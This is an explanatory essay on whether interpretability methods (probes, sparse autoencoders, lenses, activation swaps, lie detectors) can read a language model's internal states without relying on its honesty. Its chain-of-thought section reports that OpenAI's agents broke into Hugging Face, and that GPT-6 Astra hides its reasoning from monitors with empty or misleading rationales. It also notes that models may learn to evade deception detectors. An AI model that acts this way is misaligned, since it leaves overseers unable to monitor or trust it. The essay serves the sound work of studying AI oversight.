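# Can interpretability reveal what an AI system represents without the system's cooperation?

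## What does it mean to read a model without its cooperation?

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a trained model has learned and why it behaves as it does. The field exists because engineers do not write a model's abilities themselves. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), they specify how the model learns, and the training process determines what it learns. In almost all cases, developers do not understand the resulting mechanisms (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, 2025). Anyone with a copy of the model can still inspect the numbers inside it, whereas no one has comparable access to a human brain.

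That openness has given people who work on AI safety hope that they could learn what a model represents without relying on its honesty. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a model recognises when it is being tested, or whether it believes what it has just asserted. The developer can ask, but the answer is useful only if the model has the information and reports it truthfully. Whether reading the model's internal numbers instead would remove the need for honesty depends on how the reading works.

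### What there is to read

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Tokens are words or fragments of words. A table turns each token into a list of numbers, several thousand of them in a large model, and the list then passes through a series of processing stages called layers. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer uses a token's current list and the lists for earlier tokens to compute a correction, which it adds to the current list. If a layer receives the list h, it outputs h + f(h), where f(h) is the correction. After the last layer, the model converts the final list into a score for each token in its vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities. It then selects a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

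A model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine what each layer computes. Training sets them, and they stay the same from one conversation to the next. An activation is the list of numbers that the network computes at one layer for one piece of its input. The layers read from and add to a running list called the residual stream. If we give a model "The capital of France is" and then "The capital of Italy is", the weights are identical but the activations differ. Interpretability researchers want to know which of those differences represent France and Italy.

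Studying outputs means choosing inputs and recording the text that comes back. This can reveal a lot, but very different internal procedures can produce the same text. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small transformer that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. A person might do such sums by carrying digits, but the network had learned a method built on Fourier transforms, which break a pattern into waves. Researchers understood the method only in retrospect, and they could not have identified it from correct answers alone.

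Researchers were looking inside neural networks before the current generation of models existed. According to Barez and colleagues, Jeffrey Elman traced the internal states of a small network in 1991 as it processed a sentence word by word. In the mid-2010s, researchers inspected neurons by hand and found some that tracked quotation marks or the length of a line. By mid-2024, automatic methods could extract such patterns from models with billions of weights.

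The distinction between studying a model from the outside and from the inside is not sharp. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) points out that researchers often infer what an internal component does by changing it and observing how the output changes. Reading a model without its cooperation therefore still means using its behaviour, but without having to trust it.

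Williams and colleagues also separate the vehicle of a representation (the internal pattern that does the encoding) from its content (whatever the pattern stands for). Anyone with the weights can record the vehicles, but people want to know the contents, and inferring those can again depend on the model's cooperation. The content may also be false. If a model represented Sydney as the capital of Australia, a correct reading would include that mistake.

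### Being told, and reading a sign

A self-report is anything a model says about its own states, reasons or behaviour. It can fail because the model is mistaken, since a language model can explain its answer fluently whether or not the explanation draws on the states that produced the answer. Experiments on introspection can test whether models have some access to their own states that outsiders lack. A self-report can also fail because the model is deceptive, and a more capable model gives a more convincing false report. Asking again does not help much with either problem, because the model may repeat the same mistake or lie.

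The philosopher Paul Grice's distinction between natural and non-natural meaning fits this situation well. *Meaning* (Grice, 1957) gives "Those spots mean measles" as an example of natural meaning. If the patient does not have measles, the spots did not mean measles. Grice's example of non-natural meaning is three rings on a bus bell, which mean that the bus is full. The rings still mean this even if the conductor has made a mistake and the bus is half empty. Non-natural meaning depends, roughly, on a speaker who intends to produce some effect in an audience by getting the audience to recognise that intention.

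Moran (2005), in *Getting told and being believed*, argues that when someone tells us something, the central thing is believing the speaker, as opposed to believing the statement. The speaker freely gives an assurance, which Moran holds is a different kind of reason from ordinary evidence. Putriningrum, in *The Importance of Sincerity*, objects that an assurance is weak support on its own, because sincerity does not guarantee access to what the speaker is committed to. With a language model, it is not even obvious that the output gives an assurance, or that anyone vouches for it.

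A thermometer gives no assurance either, but people can trust its readings without sincerity if it is calibrated. Someone must have compared its readings with temperatures known by other means, and the user must apply it in similar conditions. As Grice's measles example shows, a sign naturally means something only if that thing is true. A reading of 39 degrees therefore does not mean fever if the thermometer has been lying on a radiator, even though the display looks the same. Someone who relies on signs instead of testimony must still trust the instrument's history, but other people can check that history without asking the patient.

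The same words can serve as both testimony and a sign. A suspect's alibi is testimony, but if his voice trembles as he gives it, a detective can treat the tremor as a sign without believing the alibi.

### Chain of thought as evidence

The chain of thought, the reasoning that many current models write out before they answer, falls between the two. It is testimony if taken as the model's explanation of itself, but a monitor can also treat it as something overheard. If a model writes that it will tamper with the tests to make a failing program pass, the monitor has learned something useful, and this hardly depends on whether the model was being sincere with its reader. AI companies rely on this kind of monitoring. OpenAI brought in strict controls on training and testing after its own agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, and it monitors full transcripts of its GPT-6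 Astra model, including the chain of thought, for misbehaviour.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, states that the model is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitorability means how well a monitor can work out particular facts about a model's behaviour from its chain of thought. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the tests behind this statement. Astra performed a task, a second model acting as the monitor answered a question about what Astra had done, and OpenAI compared that answer with an independently known one. In some of the tests, OpenAI planted a hint or made another controlled change to the task, and the monitor had to say whether the change had influenced Astra's answer. Both missed cases and false alarms lower the score.

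Most of the decline occurs because Astra writes less. Its chains of thought are shorter, more often empty or nearly so, and leave out evidence that the monitor needs. The gap mostly closes when the chains of thought are longer, but it remained in two groups of tests, one on destructive actions and one on health questions involving a patient's opinion. In those tests, the planted change shifted Astra's answers, but the written reasoning gave a rationale that seemed independent of the change. A plausible rationale like this is harder to catch than an empty chain of thought because the reader has no sign that anything is missing.

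OpenAI also measured how well Astra can control its chain of thought. Each test pairs an ordinary problem with an instruction about the chain of thought, such as to avoid certain words or write only in lower case. Among chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instruction in 60.9% of cases. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 16.1% of cases, and GPT-5.5 Thinking in only 1.7%. One problem asked which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse", and the instruction was to think about anything else. Astra answered correctly, although its chain of thought described sunlight on a wooden desk and dust floating in the air.

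The chain of thought still has some value. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can conceal reasoning that a task truly requires inside unrelated text, and the evidence that it can evade monitors comes largely from tests that instructed it to do so. Monitors that saw only Astra's actions and final outputs did better than they had with its predecessor. But Astra's greater control over its written reasoning came with a greater ability to work without any, and to that extent the text covers less of the computation. Fortune (2026) reported that safety experts also worried about Astra's looped transformer, a design that runs activations through the same layers repeatedly before producing a word. They mainly feared that other companies would copy and extend the technique until a model's reasoning steps were wholly opaque. OpenAI says it is quite confident that architecture does not explain the change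 in controllability, but it concludes that auditors need methods beyond the chain of thought and names activation monitoring as one candidate.

### Four forms of reliance

A reader who examines a model's activations instead of its text can still depend on the model in at least four ways.

*Reliance on statements* is the most obvious way to depend on a model's cooperation, because the finding holds only if the model tells the truth. A developer who asks a model whether it noticed that a scenario was a test, and records the answer, relies on its statement. Experiments on a model's activations can rely on statements too, though less obviously. If a researcher strengthens a pattern in the activations, asks the model what it notices, and names the pattern after the reply, the evidence for the name is a self-report.

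*Reliance on examples* means that a tool works only if someone correctly labelled the examples it was built from as honest, true or deceptive. A probe, for instance, is a small classifier that learns to predict a label from a model's activations. Engineers might train one to distinguish a thousand answers they believe are honest from a thousand they believe are lies. If the model was lying in a tenth of the supposedly honest answers, the probe learns from wrong labels, and testing it on more answers labelled the same way will not expose the mistake.

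A tool may also use the model itself, or a copy of it, to interpret the activations. This is *reliance on a copy*. For example, a researcher might feed an activation from one run of a model into a second copy and prompt the copy to describe it in words. The researcher doesn't have to trust a statement from the original, because it hasn't made one. But the copy had the same training, so if that training left the original with a blind spot or a tendency to avoid some subject, the copy probably has it too.

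Lastly, *reliance on undistorted states* means that a finding holds only if nothing has changed the model's internal states in a way that makes the tool's readings wrong. If a developer runs a deception detector during training and penalises the model each time the detector fires, the model may learn to deceive less, or it may learn to deceive with activations that the detector misses. The second outcome can happen without anyone intending it, so a reading can go wrong even when the model is not scheming, despite what the word "cooperation" might suggest.

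### A human example

Neuroscientists have built something close to the machine that interpretability researchers want. In a May 2023 *Nature Neuroscience* paper, Jerry Tang, Amanda LeBel, Shailee Jain and Alexander Huth of the University of Texas at Austin described a decoder that turns brain activity into running text. A scanner measures the activity through blood flow. According to the US National Institutes of Health's *Brain decoder turns a person's brain activity into words* (2023), three people each listened to 16 hours of spoken stories in the scanner, and the team built a separate decoder for each of them. For new recordings, the decoder searches for a sequence of words whose predicted brain response matches the measured one. When one participant heard "I don't have my driver's license yet", the decoder produced "she has not even started to learn to drive yet". UT Austin News' *Brain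 Activity Decoder Can Reveal Stories in People’s Minds* (2023) reports that the output closely matched the intended meaning about half the time.

The decoder didn't need participants to say anything, but it depended on their cooperation in two ways. The first was reliance on examples. To train it, a person had to spend hours in a scanner following the stories, since recordings of a wandering mind would have gone into the training data under the wrong words. The second was reliance on undistorted states. Even a trained decoder could not reproduce what participants were hearing when they resisted by naming and imagining animals, or by telling themselves a different story, while the audio played. This resembles Astra's sunlit desk, except that Astra disguised its written reasoning and the volunteers disguised the signal itself.

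In 2023, a decoder trained on one person could not decode another. Tang and Huth published a way around this in *Current Biology* in February 2025, and their earlier conference paper, *Semantic decoding across participants and stimulus modalities* (2024), describes the method. Decoders are first trained on reference participants' brain activity during 10 hours of stories. The new person then takes in a shorter set of stories or silent films that the reference participants have also had, and a converter learns to translate the new person's brain activity into theirs. The reference decoders can then decode the translated activity. When the converter was trained on 70 minutes of silent film, decoding of a new story scored 8.3 standard deviations above chance, compared with 9.2 for 70 minutes of stories and 15.3 for a decoder trained for 10 hours on the person's own brain activity. A little over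 an hour of film therefore gave more than half of the full performance, without training on any language data from the person being decoded.

The improved system requires much less effort from participants, but it still works only with people who take part willingly in the training. *Improved Brain Decoder Holds Promise for Communication in People With Aphasia* (Airhart, 2025) reports this limit and adds that thinking other thoughts still makes the results unusable. Tang and Huth also raise a privacy concern, that people may not realize what their data can reveal when the decoder is calibrated on films but produces language. For an interpreter, this difference between the calibration material and the decoded output is attractive, because it suggests calibrating a tool where the subject has no reason to resist and then applying it where the subject might. With language models, whether the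 calibration carries over from harmless to sensitive material has to be tested case by case.

Language models also differ from the volunteers in ways that make them easier to read. A model cannot refuse to be examined, and its developers can record every activation exactly, run the same input a thousand times, and change a single number to see the effect. This makes the vehicles of representation easier to access, but researchers still have to interpret their contents.

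### Which forms of reliance are fatal?

A claim that a reading is independent of the model's cooperation can be tested by asking what would happen if the model were mistaken about itself or insincere. If the reading would then be wrong, and no check that doesn't rely on the model would show the error, the claim fails. If there is such a check, the claim holds, but with conditions.

Relying on the model's own statements defeats the claim to have read it without its cooperation. If someone later confirms a statement by other means, the confirmation is the evidence. Relying on a copy of the model to describe an activation is just as damaging if the only reason to believe the description is that the copy gave it. But a researcher can also test the description. If it implies that changing the activation in a certain way will change the model's behaviour in a certain way, and it does, then the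 copy has only suggested a hypothesis, which could have come from anywhere. Relying on the copy then qualifies the claim rather than defeating it, to the extent that the test could have failed.

When a tool is trained on labeled examples, the claim that it works without the model's cooperation depends on where the labels come from. The claim fails if the labels rest on the model's own statements about itself, or on an assumption that it was being honest at the time, because the tool then relies on what the model says through its training data. If the labels rest on facts the engineers know independently, such as a secret they trained into the model, the claim holds only for similar cases, since those are what the tool was calibrated on. The tool may well work on other cases, but that needs separate evidence.

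Reliance on undistorted states is usually the mildest of the four, because every instrument has it. A thermometer on a radiator gives a wrong reading, but that doesn't mean it depends on the patient's word. The reliance becomes fatal when the subject, or the training that shaped it, can cause the distortion and leave no trace that investigators know how to look for. The Texas volunteers could cause distortion simply by thinking about animals, but they couldn't hide it, because the researchers knew which story was playing.

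## How are a model's internal states read?

A saved activation is a list of unlabeled numbers. In Williams and colleagues' terms, the researcher has the vehicle but still has to find the content.

To find out what a model's internal states represent, researchers can train a classifier on examples that people have labelled, search for patterns that recur across millions of activations, or translate an activation into the model's vocabulary. They can also change an activation and watch what the model does.

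### Linear probes

An activation in a real model has thousands of numbers. A linear probe multiplies each one by a fixed weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. To tell when a model is processing a true statement, a researcher could write a few hundred true statements and a few hundred false ones, run the model on all of them, and save the activation from one layer at the end of each statement.

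Suppose the activations for the true statements average (2, 1, 0) and those for the false statements average (0, 1, 2). Subtracting the second average from the first gives (2, 0, −2), the direction from false to true. To score an activation, the researcher multiplies each of its numbers by the corresponding number in the direction and adds the results. The true average scores 4 and the false average scores −4, so the researcher sets the threshold halfway between them, at 0. A new activation of (1.5, 3, 0.5) scores 3 + 0 − 1 = 2, so the probe classifies the statement as true.

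The middle number of that activation is 3, while in both averages it is 1. The probe's direction has a zero in that position, so the difference doesn't affect the score. A probe can therefore give a clear result for an activation quite unlike its training examples, and the user can't tell from the score that the activation is unusual.

Researchers often use logistic regression, in which a computer chooses the weights w and an offset b to bring 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·h + b))) as close as possible to the labels, which are 1 for true and 0 for false. This method gives a probability as well as a true-or-false verdict.

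A probe needs only activations from the model, and a person supplies the question and the labelled examples. They can label statements about geography by checking an atlas, but labels for a deception probe are much harder to get.

### Sparse autoencoders

A probe tests only for what a researcher has chosen to look for. Researchers developed sparse autoencoders to try to list what a model represents without making that choice in advance.

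Such a list is hard to make by recording what each neuron, an individual unit inside a layer, responds to, because many neurons respond to several things that seem unrelated. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes this property, called polysemanticity, as widespread in large language models. A popular explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has dimensions and each feature has its own direction in the space of activations. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes these directions as almost orthogonal, meaning nearly at right angles to each other. Three dimensions have room for only three directions at right angles, but several thousand dimensions have room for a vast number that are close to it. The features then interfere with each other only a little, provided that few are active at once.

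A sparse autoencoder tries to recover those directions. It is a small network with two parts. The encoder turns an activation h into a much longer list of feature strengths, f₁ to fₘ, none of them below zero. The decoder multiplies each strength by a learned direction for that feature, and adds everything up to get a reconstruction, ĥ. Engineers train both parts on a large collection of activations to make this quantity as small as possible:

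‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, which is the sum of the squared differences between each number in the activation and its reconstruction. The second term is the sparsity penalty, which grows when more features are used or when they are stronger, and λ sets how heavily this penalty is weighted.

For example, if the activation is (3, 4, 0.1) and λ is 0.1, an autoencoder could describe the activation exactly with three directions along the axes, at strengths of 3, 4 and 0.1. The error would be zero and the penalty 0.71. If the dictionary also contains the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0), the autoencoder can use that one alone, at a strength of 5. The reconstruction is then (3, 4, 0), with an error of 0.01 and a penalty of 0.5, for a total of 0.51. Training favours this second description, which is simpler but leaves out the 0.1 and any important information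 it carried.

The features have no names at this stage. To name one, researchers run the model on a lot of text, collect the passages where the feature is strongest, and ask a person or a language model what the passages have in common. They can then test the name by using it to predict the feature's strength on new passages. These names are often too simple. The Astral Codex Ten post *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes a feature that researchers had taken to mean "God". On closer inspection, such a feature could activate on any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, and even on text with no logical connection to the name.

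The autoencoder requires many activations from the model, but no examples labelled as honest or deceptive. A human chooses the text, the size of the dictionary and the value of λ, and writes or approves the feature names. If a copy of the same model proposes the names, the method relies partly on that copy, though anyone can check a name against the passages.

Avoiding labels reduces accuracy. *Methodological disaster zone*, a commentary published on Stanford University's website, mentions that sparse autoencoders do worse than even simple baselines on AxBench, a benchmark for detecting and steering concepts. Two autoencoders trained on the same model can also produce different dictionaries, so there may be no single right answer about what the model represents.

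### The logit lens and the Jacobian lens

Lenses avoid the naming problem by using words that the model already has. A model gets its token scores, or logits, by rescaling the final activation and multiplying it by a fixed matrix, U. The logit lens applies the same operation to an activation h from an earlier layer:

scores = U · norm(h)

The result is the prediction the model would make if the remaining layers added nothing. *J-Space* (2026), an article on Hugging Face, tries this on Gemma, a small open Google model with 34 layers. The prompt is "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". At lower layers the lens gives tentative continuations such as "been" and "not". The words "spider" and "legs" appear only after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29.

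The logit lens works poorly in early layers because it reads them as if they encoded information in the same way as the last layer. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic designed the Jacobian lens to correct for this, and describe it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The method estimates how the rest of the network would, on average, transform a layer's activation.

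Call the activation at some layer and position h(t), and the final-layer activation at the same or a later position z(t′). If someone changes h(t) slightly, z(t′) changes too. The Jacobian ∂z(t′)/∂h(t) is a table of these effects. The entry in row i and column j is the change in the i-th number of z(t′) for each unit of a very small change in the j-th number of h(t). The Anthropic researchers compute this table for many positions in a thousand prompts of ordinary text, and take the average:

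J = E[ ∂z(t′) / ∂h(t) ], over all prompts and all positions with t′ ≥ t

Each layer has its own J. For an activation h, the lens computes token scores as U · norm(Jh). The highest-scoring tokens are the words that h makes the model more likely to say, now or later, on average across contexts.

Averaging over contexts separates a general tendency to say a word from effects specific to one context. For example, if a small change to h raises the score of "spider" by 0.8 in one context and by 0.6 in another, its average effect on "spider" is 0.7. If the same change raises the score of "Tuesday" by 0.9 in the first context and lowers it by 0.9 in the second, its average effect on "Tuesday" is zero.

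On the Gemma prompt, the Jacobian lens shows "spiders" at layer 21 and ranks it first in layers 22 to 24. At layer 25, words such as "legs" and "claws" rank above it. The intermediate step therefore appears several layers earlier than with the logit lens. Anthropic's researchers also asked their model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply. It simply counted to five, but the lens showed "halfway" and "done", which appear in neither the prompt nor the answer.

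To build the lens, researchers need the model's weights and a body of ordinary text, but no labelled examples or names. The lens does not rely on the model's statements, since "spider" can top the list whatever the model goes on to output. It does rely to a limited extent on a copy of the model, because J and U both come from the model. But the translation is a fixed calculation that anyone can inspect, unlike the descriptions an activation verbaliser generates.

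The more serious limitation is that the lens doesn't cover everything the model represents. It has one direction per token, so concepts that need several tokens are hard to read, and a word with two meanings gives an ambiguous reading. In roughly the first third of the network, the readings are mostly noise. The lens can also miss anything the model represents in a form not ready to be put into words.

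### Steering, patching and swapping

An intervention is a deliberate change to an activation, made to see whether behaviour changes as predicted. In steering, the simplest kind, the researcher chooses a direction v, perhaps from a probe or a sparse autoencoder, and replaces the activation h with h + αv, where α sets the strength. In 2024, Anthropic strengthened a feature in Claude that appeared to represent the Golden Gate Bridge. TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries* reports that the model then brought up the bridge in its answers no matter how irrelevant it was.

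Patching replaces an activation in one run of a model with an activation saved from another run. A researcher might give a model "2 + 3 =" and save the activation at one layer, then give it "4 + 5 =" and overwrite the activation at the same layer with the saved one. If the score for "5" goes up, the saved activation carried something that the later layers use to produce the sum. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) reports patching experiments on arithmetic in several language models. In every model and task, patching raised the score of the answer to the prompt that the saved activation came from. In GPT-J, the average effect was 2.65 logits for addition and 1.57 for multiplication.

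Anthropic's researchers used a more selective method, which exchanges one concept for another and leaves the rest of the activation alone. Let s be the Jacobian lens direction for "spider" and n the direction for "ant". Any activation can then be written as

h = a·s + b·n + r

where r is the part that neither direction accounts for. Swapping the two coordinates gives h′ = b·s + a·n + r. If the activation had 5 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant", it now has 0.5 of "spider" and 5 of "ant".

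Researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 how many legs the animal that spins webs has, and it normally answered 8. When they replaced "spider" with "ant" in the model's internal state, it answered 6. The model had to identify the animal and then recall its number of legs, and changing the result of the first step changed the result of the second.

A similar swap works on plans. After the line "The soldier marched into the night", the lens showed that the model was planning to use "fight" as the rhyme. When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light" in that plan, the next line ended in "morning light" instead of "coming fight". The word before the rhyme also changed, so the plan was affecting the line before the model reached the rhyme.

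To intervene, a researcher must be able to run the model with altered activations and record its output. The researcher also supplies a hypothesis about what the activation represents and a prediction that could turn out wrong. Claude's answer of 6 was good evidence even though it was false.

### Information that is present and information that is used

An accurate probe shows that an activation contains some information, but the model may not use it. For example, an activation might consist of two numbers. The first determines the next word, and the second records whether the text is in French, but no later layer uses the second number. A probe for French would always be right, but setting the second number to zero would not change the output.

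Barez and colleagues recount that researchers between 2016 and 2019 used probes to find a wide range of information in activations, such as the grammatical roles of words and the length of a sentence. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* reports that the arithmetic concepts it studied were decodable in 179 of 180 cases. When almost everything is decodable, a successful probe reveals little about how the model does the arithmetic.

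A probe may also score well because it has learned the task itself, even if the model doesn't represent the property being tested. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check for this in 2019, called a control task. The researcher gives every word in the vocabulary a random label, so that "dog" might always be a 3 and "run" always a 1, and trains the same type of probe to predict these labels. The model cannot have learned the labels, since they didn't exist when it was trained. If the probe succeeds anyway, it has memorised which word goes with which label. Hewitt and Liang define the probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A probe that scored 97% on parts of speech and 95% on random labels would have a selectivity of only 2 points, so its 97% would be weak evidence that the model represents parts of speech. When Hewitt and Liang applied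 the test to ELMo, a language model of the time, they found that popular probes were not selective.

Another check is to test probes on an untrained network. Kelly Zhang and Samuel Bowman reported in 2018 that probes for grammatical categories did surprisingly well on a network with random weights, at least when the probes had plenty of training examples. A random network scrambles its input but keeps most of the information in it, so a probe can identify each word and memorise its usual category.

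Sparse autoencoders trained on transformers with random weights have produced features that score about as well on common measures of quality as features from trained models. This may be because text already has a structure of many overlapping features, which random weights largely preserve. If so, a readable feature may describe the text rather than anything the model has learned. Some features from trained models clearly do reflect learned computation, but an average score often cannot show whether a particular autoencoder has found any.

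Amnesic probing, which Yanai Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021, tests more directly whether a model uses the information a probe finds. The researcher trains a probe, deletes its direction from the activations and checks whether the model gets worse at its task. In the earlier example, the activation was (1.5, 3, 0.5) and the direction was (2, 0, −2). Subtracting a quarter of the direction leaves (1, 3, 1), which scores 0, so the probe can no longer tell true from false. A new probe might find the same information along another direction, so the researcher repeats the procedure until linear probes do no better than chance. The researcher also deletes the same number of random directions, to see how much harm any deletion would do. Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between how well a probe could read a property and how much the model depended on it.

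### What an intervention proves

An intervention gives stronger evidence than a probe because its result depends on whether the model uses the information. If no later layer used the "spider" direction, the probe would be just as accurate, but the swap would leave the answer at 8. The new answer of 6 is also stronger evidence than just any change would be. Almost any damage to an activation could stop the model from answering 8, but it would be much less likely to produce 6, which the researchers had a reason to expect.

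It still doesn't show exactly what the direction represents. The "ant" direction might stand for ants, for insects in general, or for something close to "has six legs", and all three would produce a 6. Researchers can narrow this down by asking other questions about the same concept. When Anthropic's team swapped "France" for "China" and asked for a capital, a language and a continent, the model answered Beijing, Chinese and Asia. But *J-Space* reports that such swaps gave the right new answer in only 76 of 192 trials at ordinary strength, and in 101 at double strength. The directions evidently carry something the model uses to answer several questions, but either they don't carry the whole concept or the model has other ways to reach the original answer.

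One experiment shows such a second route. Researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and swapped its representation of Spanish for French. When they asked for a famous author who wrote in the language of the passage, the model's answer changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote in good Spanish. The swap had changed the information the model used to answer a question about the language, but not the information it used to write in that language. Someone reading the lens would have seen only the first kind of information. In the layers where the lens works best, the lens directions active at any one time account for no more than about a tenth of the variation in activations, beyond what random directions would explain.

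A negative result is also ambiguous. If deleting a direction changes nothing, the model may never have used that direction, or another part of the network may have compensated.

A positive result can also mislead, because an intervention may put the network into a state that never occurs naturally. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues showed in 2023 that patching along a chosen direction can activate a normally dormant pathway. The output then changes as predicted, even though the model doesn't ordinarily use that direction for the task. This objection applies less to the spider experiment than to most, because the lens had shown "spider" before anyone intervened and the same method worked on quite different material.

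### The linear representation hypothesis

Probes, sparse autoencoders and lenses are all used to find directions in a model's activation space. They rely on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a model represents each concept as a direction, and that the concept applies more strongly the further the activation extends in that direction. In symbols, h ≈ a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …, where h is the activation, each v is a concept's direction and each a is its strength. If this is right, a weighted sum of the activation's values can measure a concept's strength, and adding a multiple of the concept's direction to the activation can increase or decrease it.

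The success of simple probes and many steering experiments suggests that the hypothesis is often close to the truth, but it has counterexamples. In 2024, Joshua Engels and colleagues found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and the months in another. No single direction can represent a circle, because the last day of the week has to be next to the first. The same year, Róbert Csordás and colleagues trained small recurrent networks to repeat a sequence of symbols. The networks distinguished positions in the sequence by the size of their activations instead of the direction, with each position on its own scale.

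*The world inside neural networks*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, shows what can go wrong when an intervention ignores the shape that a model's activations form. The researchers studied a model of the mountain car problem, in which a car moves along a hilly track. They took the activations for two positions of the car and moved in a straight line from one to the other. Along the way the model's output became garbled, and sometimes the line crossed the activation for a third position, so the car seemed to teleport there. Similarly, the point halfway between three o'clock and nine o'clock on a clock face is the centre of the dial, which doesn't correspond to any time.

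*belief manifolds and how to steer along them* describes a recent "geometric turn" towards methods that follow curved shapes and treat straight lines as a special case. Assuming straight lines causes fewer problems for reading a model's states than for steering them, since a weighted sum can still tell the left half of a circle from the right half. But a researcher who assumes that each concept is a straight direction may mistake one part of a curved representation for the whole concept, and a probe that is accurate on a narrow set of examples would not reveal the error.

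### Cammarata's claim that networks are already readable

Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher now at Goodfire, helped establish that neurons are hard to interpret, but in October 2026 he said that he had been wrong. He published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* on 15 October. Exame's *Uma nova teoria pode ajudar a decifrar o ‘pensamento’ da IA* (2026) reports his statement that almost the whole network is interpretable if one looks closely enough. If he is right, researchers may not need sparse autoencoders to untangle a network, because they could read its neurons directly.

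Cammarata's best-known example is a neuron in an early image-recognition network, InceptionV1, that responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers had long treated it as a case of unrelated concepts sharing a neuron. The introductory post *what are polysemantic neurons* states that experiments on neurons like this one had looked for a shared property and found none. Cammarata says the shared property is a V shape. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, the neuron also fires for pool tables, but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. These extra cases support the explanation because it could have failed on any of them. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* adds that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as their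 common feature.

Cammarata thinks most neurons that seem to respond to a mixture of unrelated things develop through "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts with one job and takes on related ones during training. The commentary *I Can See Everything* quotes his essay at length. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then extended to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Another fired mostly on "pr" but also on encoded web addresses and some Bengali, and Cammarata thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture. But when the addresses were decoded and the Bengali was translated, both turned out to contain more "pr" words.

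His figures for language models come from what he calls preliminary audits. A neuron's value can move in two directions, positive or negative, and each direction is called a pole. In Qwen3-32B, a large open model, he estimates that "roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job", often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%. He reports similar results for other models, the largest with a trillion parameters or more, and says he will give the details in a companion paper.

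Press coverage compared these numbers with an older one. In 2023, Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, and he now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500. The sampling error is about 4 percentage points, so chance cannot explain the difference, but the two figures probably don't measure the same thing. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes the older test, in which GPT-4 wrote a short explanation for each neuron, and the explanation captured more than half of the variance in activity for 5,203 neurons (1.7%). A neuron could fail that test and still have one main meaning by Cammarata's standard, for instance if its weaker activations follow some other pattern. *I Can See Everything* also warns against comparing the two figures directly.

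Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but thinks Cammarata too readily counts neurons as having a single meaning. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that several of the examples still look polysemantic to him, and that he called the essay "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". Cammarata argues that neurons often look polysemantic because the observer hasn't yet found the right explanation. But an observer can also see a single meaning that isn't there, since allowing enough offshoots can connect almost anything. To settle the question, someone would have to write down explanations in advance and test how well they predict activity on new text, including weak activity. The essay has not been peer reviewed, and Cammarata calls it a working hypothesis.

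Nanda also doubts that understanding each neuron would give a complete picture. Hindustan Times reports his example of a neuron for pointed objects that could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a representation of socks. Among a million neuron poles, the unexplained 2% to 4% would be 20,000 to 40,000 poles, which could easily include something a safety researcher would want to know.

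Cammarata argues that understanding accumulates, because each neuron someone explains limits what its neighbours could be doing. He therefore thinks mapping a whole network may be easier than isolating one vague concept, such as deception. He considers deception a useful starting point, but thinks the mechanisms behind a model's deceptive behaviour probably have finer structure that a single label would hide. No one has yet mapped a whole frontier model, and developers who want to detect deception today mostly start with that single label.

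## Does a detector depend on honest examples?

When a probe is trained on labelled examples, the labels determine what its score means. If the labels separate true statements from false ones, the probe measures whatever distinguishes those two groups in the model's activations, even if its makers call it a lie detector.

### Labels from a table of facts

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, built an early detector of this kind. They took most of their labels from reference tables. They used a table of chemical elements to write the true statement "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1", then swapped in a number from a randomly chosen row to make the false statement "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". They did the same for cities, inventions, animals and companies. For a sixth topic, scientific facts, ChatGPT wrote the statements and two people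 checked them. The dataset had 6,084 sentences.

Azaria and Mitchell trained a small neural network to predict these labels from a language model's activations. They always tested the network on a topic it hadn't been trained on, so it couldn't succeed by learning facts about, say, chemistry. At the best layer, it was right 71% of the time for OPT-6.7b and 83% for Llama 2 7B, compared with 50% for guessing. Prompting OPT to judge the statements itself did little better than guessing. The network also wasn't just measuring the probability the language model gave a sentence. OPT gave "The Earth is flat" a much higher probability than "The world is round and rotates", but the network put the chance of truth at 3% for the first and 62% for the second.

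None of this required the model to be honest, because the labels were based on facts about the world. But the classifier doesn't detect lies, despite the paper's title. In the main experiment, the models read sentences that someone else had written, so they weren't asserting anything. And a model that repeats a common misconception in good faith produces a false statement without lying.

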